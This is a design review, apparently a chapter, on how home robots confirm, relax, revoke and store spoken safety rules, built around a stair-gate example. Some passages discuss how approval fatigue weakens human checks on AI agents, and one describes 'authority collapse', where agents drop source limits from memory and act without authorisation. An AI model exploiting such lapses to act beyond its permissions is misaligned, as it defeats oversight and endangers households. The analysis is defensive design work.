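The standing rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving each action, but Yan found no reliable time saving. People spent about 98 seconds answering the remaining prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for writing the four rules. Over many days the rules would probably save time, since people would write them only once.

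After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs.

Under most of the "standing" rules, participants still had to decide each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

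The broad categories explain part of this. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the participant had requested. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked only overreach in the simulated day, but only ten of the 35 people chose it, and participants couldn't know beforehand that every such action would be overreach.

A parent could make the same choice by setting the stair gate to "ask me first". The robot would then stop and ask on every laundry trip, and one hurried "yes" from the kitchen would let it through while the toddler was at the gate. With a keep-out rule, the parent decides before getting busy. If a designer offers "ask" as an option, the robot should tell the user roughly how often it will ask, as Yan also recommends for software agents.

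### Why the experiment can't identify a cause

These results don't show that writing rules makes people careless, because the groups differed in when they made decisions, how many actions each decision covered, who or what wrote the rules, and which prompts they saw. Yan therefore compares the designs as complete packages.

The 67% approval rate also excludes some cases of overreach. People who approved each action saw all seven cases, while people with standing rules saw only those that fell under "ask". Cases where someone felt strongly enough to choose "never" weren't counted, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts. But this filtering can't explain the whole difference in protection. With automatic decisions included, 60% of all overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved each action.

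Assignment was not fully random either, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group. Excluding them left just 16 people in that group, but the gap was similar, at 25.0 points, so the late recruits seem unlikely to have caused it.

One possible explanation is that people who chose "ask" feel they have already dealt with the risk and treat each prompt as a formality. Another is that the routine actions in the approve-everything group may have made the odd ones stand out, but automated review also removed routine actions, and its approval rate was only 46%. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to show everyone identical prompts and vary only whether they had written a rule beforehand.

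It is also unclear how many approvals were mistakes. All 31 people who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm the flight agreed, perhaps because they were happy for it to call. Other approvals are harder to explain this way, because participants had said before the task that the assistant should never take certain actions, yet approved 24 of the 56 prompts for those actions under "ask" rules. They may have changed their minds or stopped thinking about it, and the data can't distinguish the two. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did, so that feeling wouldn't have helped them notice mistakes.

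### How approving becomes a habit

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. It could develop in the household example, where 5% of constraints are wrong and the parent sees an average of 19 correct ones before each error. For those 19, reading carefully takes longer than tapping "yes" without reading and produces the same answer. Approving an error has no immediate effect, so skipping the check feels safe.

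Software developers describe this pattern in their own work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the agent was supposed to save time, but "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

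Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. A high approval rate indicates carelessness only if too many of the approved requests were bad. In the household example, a perfectly attentive parent would approve 95% of the constraints.

Change over time is more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Requests for changes fell by half, and comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

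Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, partly because comments declined most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved, because they would find less wrong with it. The agents received updates during the period, and the study did not directly measure code quality, so the reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, that the code needed less attention.

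AI agents can misuse files when people give up on confirmation prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deletions and leaks. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do. People are more likely to post about failures than about uneventful use, so these counts don't measure how often automatic approval causes harm.

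The evidence only partly applies to robots. Developers can face hundreds of prompts in a session, many of them cryptic commands, while the family might check 72 constraints once and a few more each month. A parent also has a much stronger reason to care about the stair gate than a developer has to care about a routine command. But the developers skimmed even though they were doing their own jobs, and a parent may be answering while holding a toddler. The studies by Shankar and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues used set tasks, so they can't show what happens after weeks of living with a robot.

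*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising automation gradually weakens the skills needed to supervise it. The paper recommends building in deliberate pauses and rotating reviewers. A hospital could rotate the staff who check its delivery robots. A household has only one or two adults, so designers of home robots have to reduce the number of checks instead.

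### Batching questions by room

Confirming the 12 constraints for each room in one session reduces 72 interruptions to six. If we assume the parent needs 20 seconds to get back to what they were doing after each interruption, the total time falls from 36 minutes to 14. The parent still has to make 72 decisions, which take 12 minutes either way.

Hu and colleagues found that people had to reconstruct the context when questions came after the task, which is a reason to hold each session in the room itself. The robot can also wait until the person seems interruptible. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), one version of a robot approached with a request only after its software had classified the person as interruptible for 2.5 seconds in a row.

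A batch makes it easy to approve everything at once. If errors are independent, a room with 12 constraints has a 54% chance of containing no errors, so the parent will often find nothing to correct and may start tapping "approve all". The robot could show the room's patches together on one map, but it should still ask for a separate answer about the gate.

### Asking only about costly mistakes

The robot could also skip the least important checks. Suppose 12 of the 72 constraints protect people or prevent serious damage. Checking only those takes two minutes. At the same 5% error rate, an average of three errors would remain among the other 60, and the usual result might be a dirty rug or a longer route.

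This fits what people already do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found no commercial software agent that adjusts its prompts to the risk, even though this was the only approach said to offer both high security and little fatigue.

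Yan's automated review shows one limit of the approach. The model referred every case of overreach to the participants, but they still approved 46% of them. Picking out the gate rule for the user to check helps only if the read-back exposes the error.

The software can also fail to select a rule that the user should see. If it mistakes the stair gate for a clothes rack, it may rank the rule as unimportant and never show it to the parent. It should therefore have the user confirm rules about stairs, heat, children and medical equipment even when its confidence is high, and the ranking should take account of where an object stands as well as how the software labels it.

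Physical boundaries can make some confirmation questions unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites a report by Anthropic that restricting Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut its permission prompts by 84%. Similarly, if the robot never enters the nursery, the family can skip confirming that room's 12 constraints, as long as everyone remembers to shut the door.

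### Cautious defaults with later correction

Under a cautious default, the robot enforces all 72 constraints immediately, with generous distances, and the parent relaxes one only when it gets in the way. This requires no setup time, and many of the constraints may never need attention.

Zhong and colleagues built a comparable system for files. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area so that the user can review them together and discard the bad ones. It asks the user right away only about irreversible actions, such as reading a password. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

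An oversized no-go patch temporarily keeps the robot out of an area, but the parent can shrink it that evening. An undersized patch may go unnoticed until the toddler gets hurt. The default should therefore favour the larger patch, and the robot should ask before shrinking one. The parent still has to check that the patch is at the right gate.

A robot with 29 unnecessary constraints might stall several times a day, and the family might decide to switch the safety filter off. Zhong and colleagues describe a software user who disabled protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A robot should make it easy to relax the one rule that blocks the hallway, so that nobody feels they have to turn off all of them.

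### Confirmation by a carer or an installer

Someone other than the user could do the checking. A carer might do it for a person with paralysis who would find it exhausting, and an installer could inspect a new robot's map before the family starts using it.

The nearest evidence comes from the therapists in Shankar and colleagues' study, but it is thin. They rated ten sets of policies for research purposes, and nobody measured how long they took or whether they would have caught an error. They did notice that the software adjusted for a person's diagnosis only when the person asked, which the users' comments could not have shown. A trained outsider may think of hazards that a family never mentions.

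An outsider also knows less about the household than the family does. An installer can see that the patch is at the kitchen gate and that there is another gate at the stairs, but can't see that the toddler reaches through the bars or goes to sleep at seven. A carer may know the routine well but want the robot to move more slowly or stay farther away than the person who lives with it would like. It makes sense for the installer to check locations and distances, and for the person affected to decide what each rule is for and when it applies.

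Professional checking could produce the same fatigue on a larger scale. An installer who visits five homes a day, each with 72 constraints, would have 360 to approve, which would take an hour of continuous checking. The installer also sees the house only as it is that day. If the family moves the stair gate a month later, the parent will have to change the rule alone.

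## Editing and revoking a constraint while the robot is in use

Household rules go out of date quickly. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) tested a robot that reminds people about family routines, and five families described departing from their normal schedule within the four-day study. The robot also had trouble navigating after somebody moved its charging dock or blocked a hallway. A parent who has confirmed the gate rule will probably need to change it before long, and may want to do so while the robot is carrying the laundry.

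### Six ways to change the gate rule

| Operation | What the parent might say | What changes in the record | What happens to the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten | "Keep a bit further from the gate" | distance goes up | grows |
| Relax | "You can go a bit closer" | distance goes down | shrinks |
| Move to another object | "I meant the kitchen gate" | object | disappears in one place and appears in another |
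| Limit in time | "Only while she's up" | scope | comes and goes |
| Suspend | "Ignore the gate for ten minutes" | status and an end time | disappears, then returns |
| Delete | "Forget about the gate" | status | disappears for good |

"You can go near the gate now" could mean any of the last three, or a request to relax the distance. Under most of these readings, the robot would behave the same way for the next few minutes but differently the next morning. A suspension therefore needs an end time, because without one the parent unintentionally deletes the rule.

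Moving a rule means adding one and removing another. To move a rule from the gate at the stairs to the kitchen gate, the software should draw the new patch before it erases the old one. If it fails between the two steps, both gates stay protected.

### Why removing a region is harder than adding one

Santos and colleagues' update merges every region into one failure set. The software therefore records that a spot on the floor is forbidden but not which rule forbade it, so it cannot carry out an instruction such as "you can go near the gate now."

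Subtracting the gate's patch from the failure set gives the wrong result where patches overlap. Suppose the parent has set the gate's buffer to 1.0 metre in the 1.2-metre hallway and asked the robot to stay 0.3 metres from the shoe rack opposite. The two patches overlap by 0.1 metres, so subtracting the whole gate patch also opens a strip that the shoe rack rule still forbids.

A safer design stores each region separately, with a link to the rule that created it, and rebuilds the failure set after every change:

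$$
F = F_{\text{map}} \cup \bigcup_{i \,\in\, \text{active}} R_i
$$

Here *F*<sub>map</sub> contains the obstacles on the robot's map and *R*<sub>i</sub> is the region for rule *i*. Deleting the gate rule removes it from the active list but leaves the shoe rack's strip in place. A rule such as "keep off the rugs" may cover several regions, so each rug needs its own link. The parent can then say "the study rug is fine" without removing the rule for the other rugs.

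Recomputing the safe set is urgent after a constraint is added, but less so after one is removed. The old safe set is then only stricter than necessary, so a delay keeps the robot off some floor it could have used but puts nobody at risk.

Tabbara and colleagues' learned filter avoids the problem of merged regions because it takes the constraint as a sentence. In their tests, the filter treated two objects in the same scene differently depending on the constraint, rather than avoiding both. To revoke a rule in such a design, the software would stop giving the filter that sentence, but it would still need a list of sentences and a way to choose among them. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* keeps a growing collection of written rules and selects some before each task, but warns that the selection may include irrelevant rules or omit critical ones. The system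 could keep selecting an obsolete gate rule until someone deletes it from the collection too.

### What happens when the list is full

Each active rule can add to the filter's work, so a designer may limit how many rules the robot holds, but even a seemingly generous limit can be too low. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, by Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 31 people each drew between 10 and 38 traffic rules, with a median of 21. A limit of 20 would have been too low for at least half of them.

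If a full list drops its oldest rule to make room for a new one, a family that adds a rule about a rug could lose the gate rule without deciding to revoke it. The gate rule is likely to be among the oldest because the parent stated it in the robot's first week. Dropping the rule that applies least often is no better, since a robot that rarely passes the stairs would drop its rule about them first.

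Refusing a new rule when the list is full keeps the old ones intact, but the new rule may concern a more urgent danger. The robot should then stay out of the area in question, tell the parent that the list is full and show which rules could be removed. Better still, it can store every rule and load only those for the rooms it is about to enter. For example, it doesn't need the stair gate rule while it is in a bedroom at the other end of the house.

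### Working out which change the person wants

A person often describes what went wrong without saying which rule would fix it. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes present PARSEC, an algorithm that starts from such a description and uses yes-or-no questions to find a constraint.

PARSEC arranges the constraints that the robot can enforce in a tree. Near the top are broad terms, such as "objects" and "distance". Lower branches combine particular terms, such as a cup and a distance, and each branch ends in a complete constraint, such as keeping the cup at least 15 centimetres from a person. The software first compares the person's sentence with the terms in the tree and gives each term a value *v*, which is 1 for an exact match. A branch with *n* terms then scores

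$$
\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i
$$

Suppose the parent says, "You went too close to the gate." The term "gate" scores 1, and "distance" scores 0.8 because it resembles "close". The branch for the gate alone scores 1 + 1 = 2, while the branch for the gate and a distance scores 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2. The robot therefore skips a level and first asks whether the problem is the distance to the gate. If "distance" had scored only 0.5, the combined branch would score 1.75, and the robot would first ask about the gate.

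To test PARSEC, Tabrez and colleagues showed people videos of a robot arm handing over a cup, pouring from it and moving it past someone at a table. Eighteen people wrote usable one-sentence corrections for all three tasks. The team calculated how many questions the algorithm would have needed for each sentence. On average, PARSEC needed fewer questions than either the tree or the sentence alone, although the difference for pouring was not significant when each sentence counted once.

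No participant answered the questions, so the result assumes that every answer would have been right. The participants had also seen a correct version of each task beside the faulty one, which a parent at home would not. Even so, judging by the sample sizes behind the statistics, the team classed only 20 of the 54 sentences as high-quality explanations.

PARSEC can only add constraints. If an oversized patch has blocked the hallway, the algorithm will search for another constraint to add, but adding constraints cannot open a route.

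*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes a system that writes a plan for a robot arm from one video of a task and lets people change the plan in either direction. The user reads the plan on a screen and asks for changes aloud, and GPT-4o rewrites it before the arm moves. Ten people had to extend a plan for wiping part of a tray so that it covered the whole surface. They made 24 requests in total, and all ended up with a working plan.

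Participants rated four of the 24 revisions as only partly satisfactory and three as unsatisfactory. Some of the partly satisfactory revisions left out a requested change, while others added changes that nobody had requested. An unrequested change to a safety rule could be serious. For example, when a parent asks for a slightly smaller distance, the revision might also delete the rule's daytime hours. The robot should therefore read back every line of the record that changed, including those the parent never mentioned.

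After the unsatisfactory revisions, people restored the previous plan and rephrased their request. An undo command is useful for safety rules too, but undoing a change that tightened a rule removes protection, so it needs the same care as any other relaxation.

In a separate test, the model handled 17 of 20 requests to pour more or less water. In one failure, the request was "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?", which asks for more water, but the model changed the plan to pour less, perhaps because of the word "less". A parent who says "don't leave so little room by the gate" could likewise get a smaller buffer instead of a larger one.

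### Corrections while the robot is moving

Merlo and colleagues' users finished editing before the robot started. In Cui and colleagues' 2023 system, "No, to the Right", a person steered a robot arm with a joystick, and spoken corrections during motion changed how the joystick's movements controlled the arm. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* groups this system with Santos and colleagues' safety updates and with later systems that use a stream of spoken corrections to retrain the robot.

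Much of the newer work concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) converts the user's input into the units in which the model outputs movements, then edits them as the model runs, without retraining it. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) also studies spoken or written corrections to otherwise unchanged VLA models. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) rewrites the robot's policy itself from remarks such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". Participants could correct faults that a vision-language model had difficulty detecting, such as when a depth measurement error made the gripper release an object too high.

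These methods change the nominal policy's movements but not the failure set. If the parent says "to the right" as the robot nears the gate, the robot swerves on this trip but may pass just as close on the next. If the parent says "to the left" and the patch is on the left, the filter will override the correction. "Not so close" could be a correction to one movement or a change to the rule, so the robot should move away at once and then ask which the parent meant.

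In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a person can change the constraint itself by pushing the robot. The robot begins with a large space of possible constraints and acts on one near the middle. When a person pushes it, the software uses the direction of the push, but not its strength, to rule out constraints under which the push would make no sense. The robot then acts on a constraint in the middle of the remaining space.

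If the constraint has *r* adjustable numbers, each correction should remove at least 1/*r* of the remaining space. That gives an upper bound on the number of corrections:

$$
K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(\tau_r\,\rho^r / \text{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)} \right\rceil
$$

Vol(*Θ*<sub>0</sub>) is the size of the starting space, *ρ* is how close the robot must get to the right answer, and *τ*<sub>r</sub> is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *r* dimensions, which is π for two. One simulated example had two numbers, each somewhere in a range 8 wide, and *ρ* was 0.02. The bound is then

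$$
\frac{\ln(\pi \times 0.02^2 / 64)}{\ln(1/2)} \approx 15.6
$$

or 16 corrections after rounding up. Xie and colleagues give 17, apparently because they left out π. Their ten runs took 12 to 17 corrections, so at least one went slightly over the bound as the formula defines it, which makes the bound a useful estimate but not a firm guarantee.

The bound also grows quickly with the complexity of the constraint. When two numbers define the constraint, ten corrections are enough to shrink the space a thousandfold. With 20 numbers, each correction is guaranteed to remove only 5% of the space, so the same reduction could take 135 corrections.

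People were satisfied much sooner than that. Fifteen participants taught a real robot arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it, using a constraint with 20 numbers. They succeeded in 84% of trials, and the successful trials took an average of 6.9 corrections.

Xie and colleagues trace most failures to mistaken corrections. Because the space of possible constraints only shrinks, one push in the wrong direction can permanently rule out the right constraint. A parent who later changes their mind has the same problem, because the software has already discarded the constraint they now want. The only way to revoke anything is to restore an earlier version of the space or start again.

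The robot also learns only about places where somebody has corrected it. In a simulation, people taught a drone to fly through a rectangular frame towards targets that were all higher than the frame. The drone learned where the top edge was but nothing about the bottom edge. A home robot that has only approached the stair gate from the living room would have learned nothing about the other side.

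### Why relaxing should need more confirmation

A family soon notices a patch that is too large, but may not notice one that is too small. The penalties used earlier for choosing questions reflect this difference: 20 for leaving a gate unprotected, 3 for blocking one needlessly and 1 for asking. Suppose the software has misread the parent with probability *p*, and a check would reveal the mistake. Checking is then worthwhile if

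$$
20p > 1 \;\text{ for relaxing}, \qquad 3p > 1 \;\text{ for tightening}
$$

The robot should ask for confirmation before relaxing a rule if there is more than a 5% chance that it misread the instruction, but before tightening one only if the chance exceeds 33%. The delay in recomputing the safe set is another reason to tighten more readily, since only a late tightening can be dangerous. But tightening can also cause problems, because a larger off-limits patch could trap the robot or stop it from bringing someone their medicine. The robot should still tighten first, and warn people about such effects.

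*GPTAlly*, by Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues, lets a user tighten or loosen a safety constraint in the same way. The system controls a robot arm that works across a table from a person. It calculates a danger score from distance and speed, and stops the arm when the score exceeds 0.8. GPT-4 turns remarks such as "I am very confident around robots" into a factor between 0 and 2 that scales the calculation, so one sentence can slow the arm down or let it move faster near the person. At a factor of 0, distance and speed don't affect the score until the arm touches someone. A separate module still enforces the manufacturer's limits, such as keeping the arm's target inside the workspace and away from the user.

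Bastin and colleagues asked 32 people to choose factors for 12 remarks, and GPT-4's choices followed a similar pattern. This suggests GPT-4 can interpret remarks about how safe people feel, but someone who feels confident isn't necessarily safer near the arm. With asymmetric confirmation, a nervous remark would take effect immediately, while a confident one would need a check before the arm came closer.

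To apply different standards, the robot has to know which kind of change it is making. Wording is an unreliable guide, as the request about space in the glass showed, so the software should compare the failure sets before and after the edit. A change relaxes protection if it permits any state that used to be off limits:

$$
F_{\text{old}} \setminus F_{\text{new}} \neq \varnothing
$$

This test also catches edits that relax a constraint without sounding like it. "I meant the kitchen gate" allows the robot onto the floor by the stairs, and "only while she's up" allows it there at night. The test catches the second edit only if the software compares the two sets at different hours.

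When the robot asks someone to confirm relaxing a constraint, it should state what the change permits, for example "I'll be able to pass 20 centimetres from the bars while she's awake." Neither Merlo and colleagues nor Bastin and colleagues tested whether a higher standard for relaxing constraints prevents mistakes, so the case for that standard rests on the difference in consequences.

### The cost of rules that only accumulate

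If users can tighten a constraint with one sentence but need a conversation to relax it, a robot may become more restricted over time. Wilde and colleagues found that trips under participants' own rules took, on average, 1.81 times as long as they would have without any rules.

The participants then chose up to 20 times between the current route for a trip and an alternative that might break some of their rules. The screen showed how long each route took and which rules it broke. All but one participant accepted at least one alternative, and they preferred the alternative in 44% of choices. These choices lowered the time ratio to 1.55 and removed about a third of the extra travel time. Participants who had drawn more rules tended to accept alternatives more often, perhaps because they hadn't foreseen their rules' combined effect.

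The software learns how many extra seconds the user will accept to keep each rule. Suppose a laundry trip takes 20 seconds past the stair gate and 50 seconds by another route. If the parent picks the shorter route, the software infers that they would accept a delay of at most 30 seconds to keep the gate rule, and if they pick the longer one, at least 30 seconds.

That works for a rug but would be dangerous for the stair gate, because a parent who accepts a shortcut while the toddler is out has not agreed to it when the toddler is at the gate. A choice about one trip also changes the weights used to plan every other trip. Wilde and colleagues intend the method for optional rules, not for those that safety regulations require. Most of their participants were engineers or engineering students, and they planned routes on a screen with nobody at risk.

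Choosing between routes is also a clumsy way to edit a rule. Some participants rejected an alternative route that broke both a minor and a major rule, though they would have accepted breaking only the minor one. Almost half of all participants wanted to change their rules directly.

The method starts with the trip for which an alternative could save the most time, and the same order would suit a home robot reviewing a family's rules. Once a month it might report, "Keeping away from the shoe rack added 40 minutes of driving. Do you still need that rule?" The family could then remove rules that no longer matter before they were tempted to switch the filter off, though the gate rule would keep its stricter check. Temporary rules could also expire by themselves.

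### When people disagree about a rule

If the robot's failure set is the union of everyone's constraints, the stricter person prevails in every disagreement. If one parent wants half a metre around the gate and the other wants a metre, the robot keeps a metre away and can't get through the hallway. This is a sensible short-term default, but if it were permanent, any resident could block tasks such as the laundry indefinitely. The robot should keep the larger distance, tell both parents which tasks this blocks, and ask them to agree on a distance.

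*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, includes conflicts between two residents and between a request and safety ground rules. The robot must handle these conflicts, not simply carry out one side's request. *LUDIUS* also separates personal preferences from household rules, which apply to everyone who meets their conditions. The gate rule is a household rule, so the robot must follow it no matter who sends the robot to the stairs.

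*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) concludes that home robots with several users need a well-designed access control mechanism (a way to determine who may do what). Such a mechanism could also determine who may change a safety constraint. The recommendation comes from an experiment on how people respond when a healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory, so it supports the need for access control more than any particular design.

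The difference between tightening and relaxing suggests one arrangement:

| Who speaks | Request to tighten | Request to relax |
|---|---|---|
| The adult who set the rule | at once | after a full read-back |
| Another adult in the household | at once | after a read-back, once the first adult agrees |
| A child | at once, but only for a short time | no change, and the robot tells a parent |
| A visitor, or a voice the robot can't identify | at once, until a resident reviews it | no change |

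Anyone can make the robot keep its distance, so a frightened visitor doesn't have to prove who they are. The time limits stop a child who forbids the whole floor from confining the robot to a corner for a week. The robot will sometimes confuse two voices, which does less harm if unknown speakers can only add protection. In Bastin and colleagues' design, by contrast, a visitor's remark that they are used to robots could let the robot move faster around anyone nearby.

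The arrangement needs to change when a rule protects an adult, who, unlike a toddler, can choose whether to relax it. A person with paralysis should not need a carer's permission to reduce the distance the carer has told the robot to keep from them, because they are the person the rule protects.

A new task can also conflict with an old rule. If a parent says, "Fetch the basket by the stair gate," they may have forgotten the rule, want a single exception or expect the robot to find another way. The robot shouldn't treat the request as revoking the rule. For household rules, *LUDIUS* requires the robot to reach the requested goal without breaking the rule. Here the robot might approach the basket from the far side or ask the parent to slide it half a metre along the hallway. If neither works, it can ask for an exception for this trip only.

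### The gate rule over several weeks

Suppose the mother has set a buffer of 0.5 metres in the stair gate rule. On Monday morning she tells the robot to keep a bit further away. The request only tightens the rule, so the robot applies it at once. It chooses 0.6 metres, because anything above 0.7 would leave it no room to pass through the hallway, and replies, "I'll keep 60 centimetres away, and I can still get through."

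```
type:      keep out
object:    stair gate
distance:  0.6 m
scope:     always, every task
set by:    mother
status:    active
```

That evening the father says, "You can go near the gate now." The robot keeps the rule in force and asks whether he means just tonight, every night or for good. He answers, "Every night, from seven till seven." The robot tells him this means it may pass right beside the bars overnight, and he confirms. Because the mother set the rule, the robot waits for her to agree on her phone before changing it.

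```
type:      keep out
object:    stair gate
distance:  0.6 m
scope:     07:00–19:00, every task
set by:    mother, changed by father
status:    active
```

On Wednesday the toddler is still awake at nine, and the mother tells the robot to stay away from the gate. The recorded time is wrong for that night only. The robot immediately restores the patch and gives the exception an end time, so the arrangement still applies on other nights.

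```
type:      keep out
object:    stair gate
distance:  0.6 m
scope:     07:00–19:00, every task
           also tonight until 07:00
set by:    mother, changed by father
status:    active
```

On Thursday afternoon a visiting six-year-old calls the robot over to the gate. The extra line in the record has expired, and the rest is unchanged. The robot stops outside the patch and tells a parent what the child asked.

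```
type:      keep out
object:    stair gate
distance:  0.6 m
scope:     07:00–19:00, every task
set by:    mother, changed by father
status:    active
```

A month later the father says, "We've moved the stair gate to the study door." The robot marks a patch at the study door and leaves the old one in place. Then it shows him both on a map and asks, "Can I go right up to the foot of the stairs now?" He realises the toddler has started playing on the bottom step, which no longer has a gate in front of it, and says no. The mother agrees, and the software splits the rule in two.

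```
rule 1:    keep out, study gate, 0.6 m
           07:00–19:00, every task, active
rule 2:    keep out, foot of the stairs, 0.6 m
           07:00–19:00, every task, active
```

When the parents take the gate down and delete rule 1, the software rebuilds the failure set from the map and rule 2. The robot can then use the study doorway again, but it still keeps away from the stairs.

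## Keeping a correction for later tasks

The family in the last example never had to repeat the gate rule because the software kept a record of it. Many robot systems don't keep such a record. In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier systems mostly used a correction once and could lose it when newer text filled the language model's limited input. With such a robot, the parent would have to repeat the gate rule before every laundry trip.

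A standing rule stays in force across tasks until someone changes it, so the software has to save more than "keep out, stair gate, 0.5 m".

### What to save with the rule

```
words:      "Stay away from the baby gate"
rule:       keep out, stair gate, 0.5 m
scope:      this gate, wherever it stands
            every task, until changed
reason:     toddler reaches through the bars
said by:    mother, 2 March
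filled in:  distance and scope (by software,
            mother confirmed on 2 March)
review:     if the gate moves or disappears,
            otherwise on 2 July
```

The parent's own words belong in the record because most of the other lines are interpretations of them. The parents can go back to the original wording if they later disagree about the rule, or if newer software can interpret language better. The "filled in" line marks the software's guesses, so a reviewer can check those first.

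The reason for a correction is the most useful guide to how far the rule extends. Three families could give a robot the same correction about a gate for different reasons. One has a toddler who reaches through the bars, so the rule should last until the child is older. Another has just painted the gate, so the rule should last a couple of days. The third has a loose gate that falls over when bumped, so the rule should last until someone fixes it. People may not give a reason unprompted, so asking "Why?" might work better than asking separately about times, places and tasks, though this needs testing with real families.

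Software can also lose track of who said something. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on software agents, describes "authority collapse", in which a program tidies up its memory and keeps a claim but drops the limits that came with its source. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and language model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. In the family's house, a visiting six-year-old could tell the robot "you can come up to the gate", and the robot could store this as "the robot may approach the gate" without recording that a child said it.

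### How robots reuse corrections about skill

Zha and colleagues' system, DROC, is an early example of a robot arm that saves spoken corrections for later. A language model first classifies a correction as being about the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or a movement ("Move a little bit to the right"). When the plan or movement is finished, the model extracts information from the corrections that might help in future, such as how far to pull a drawer handle or which drawer the user wants for stationery, and the software saves it under the name of the task.

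For a new task, the model picks out saved tasks with a similar description. The software then compares pictures of the objects and takes the closest match. The pictures matter because tasks with similar descriptions, such as "open the top drawer" and "open the bottom drawer", can involve different handles, and a grip that works on a knob won't work on a horizontal handle.

The researchers tested plan corrections on seven pairs of tasks, with three trials of each. The arm received corrections on the first task of a pair and then tried the second. It needed an average of 0 to 0.67 further corrections, depending on the type of knowledge, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a version that reused whole saved plans. In separate tests of movement skills, three of the researchers acted as users, so those results are weak evidence of how well the system works with ordinary speakers.

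*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, a system that pools corrections from many people. MEMO paraphrases each correction and files it under the action and the objects involved. It also saves code from successful attempts. A language model later groups related entries, so 50 remarks about opening 50 doors might become a few general instructions and a reusable piece of code for opening doors.

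Twenty people gave 224 corrections on 20 simulated tasks. MEMO then completed 78% of attempts at five new tasks without further help. When the researchers removed the grouping step, it completed 42%. For a version of DROC with the same corrections, the paper reports 28% in one place and 40% in another, with one figure in the text and the other in a figure caption. On a real robot arm, where people could correct it up to five times per attempt, MEMO succeeded in 88% of 25 attempts and the DROC version in 60%.

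ARCHITECT, the system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, turns each correction into a short written skill, sometimes with example code, and stores it in a library. Before the language model writes a new program for the robot, ARCHITECT gives it every skill in the library instead of searching for particular ones.

Six people corrected the arm as it stood a cup on a table, and then as it stood a pasta box on a shelf. The second task took an average of 4.67 corrections with an empty skill library and 0.83 with the skills saved from the first task. When the researchers allowed no corrections on the second task, the arm failed for all six people without the saved skills and succeeded for four of them with those skills.

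All three studies measured whether the robot finished its task or how much help it needed, and none tested a safety rule. Some steps that help with skills could damage a rule about a gate.

MEMO's paraphrasing removes details that look too specific. In one example, an instruction to place the gripper at particular coordinates becomes "move to the door handle". This makes a skill easier to reuse, but it could also turn "keep half a metre from the stair gate" into "take care near gates". MEMO also discards corrections that conflict with code from a successful attempt. If success means delivering the laundry, a trip that passed five centimetres from the gate would count as a success, and MEMO could discard the gate rule because it conflicts with the code from that trip.

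ARCHITECT shows how software can widen a correction. One person told the arm to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf" and not to let go too early. The resulting skill covers placing any held object on a shelf, table or tray, and lowers the arm until it detects a force of about 5 newtons. The person had not mentioned trays or a force value. They would probably want the wider version for a placing skill, but software could widen a rule about one gate to all gates in the same way, which would keep the robot out of the kitchen.

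### Why forgetting a safety rule is worse

A robot that fails to retrieve a skill usually makes a visible mistake, and someone corrects it again. If it fails to retrieve the gate rule, it delivers the laundry as usual, so nobody thinks to repeat the rule.

Small omission rates also add up. If the software retrieves the rule with probability 0.95 in each of 20 independent tasks, the chance that it misses the rule at least once is

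$$
1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64
$$

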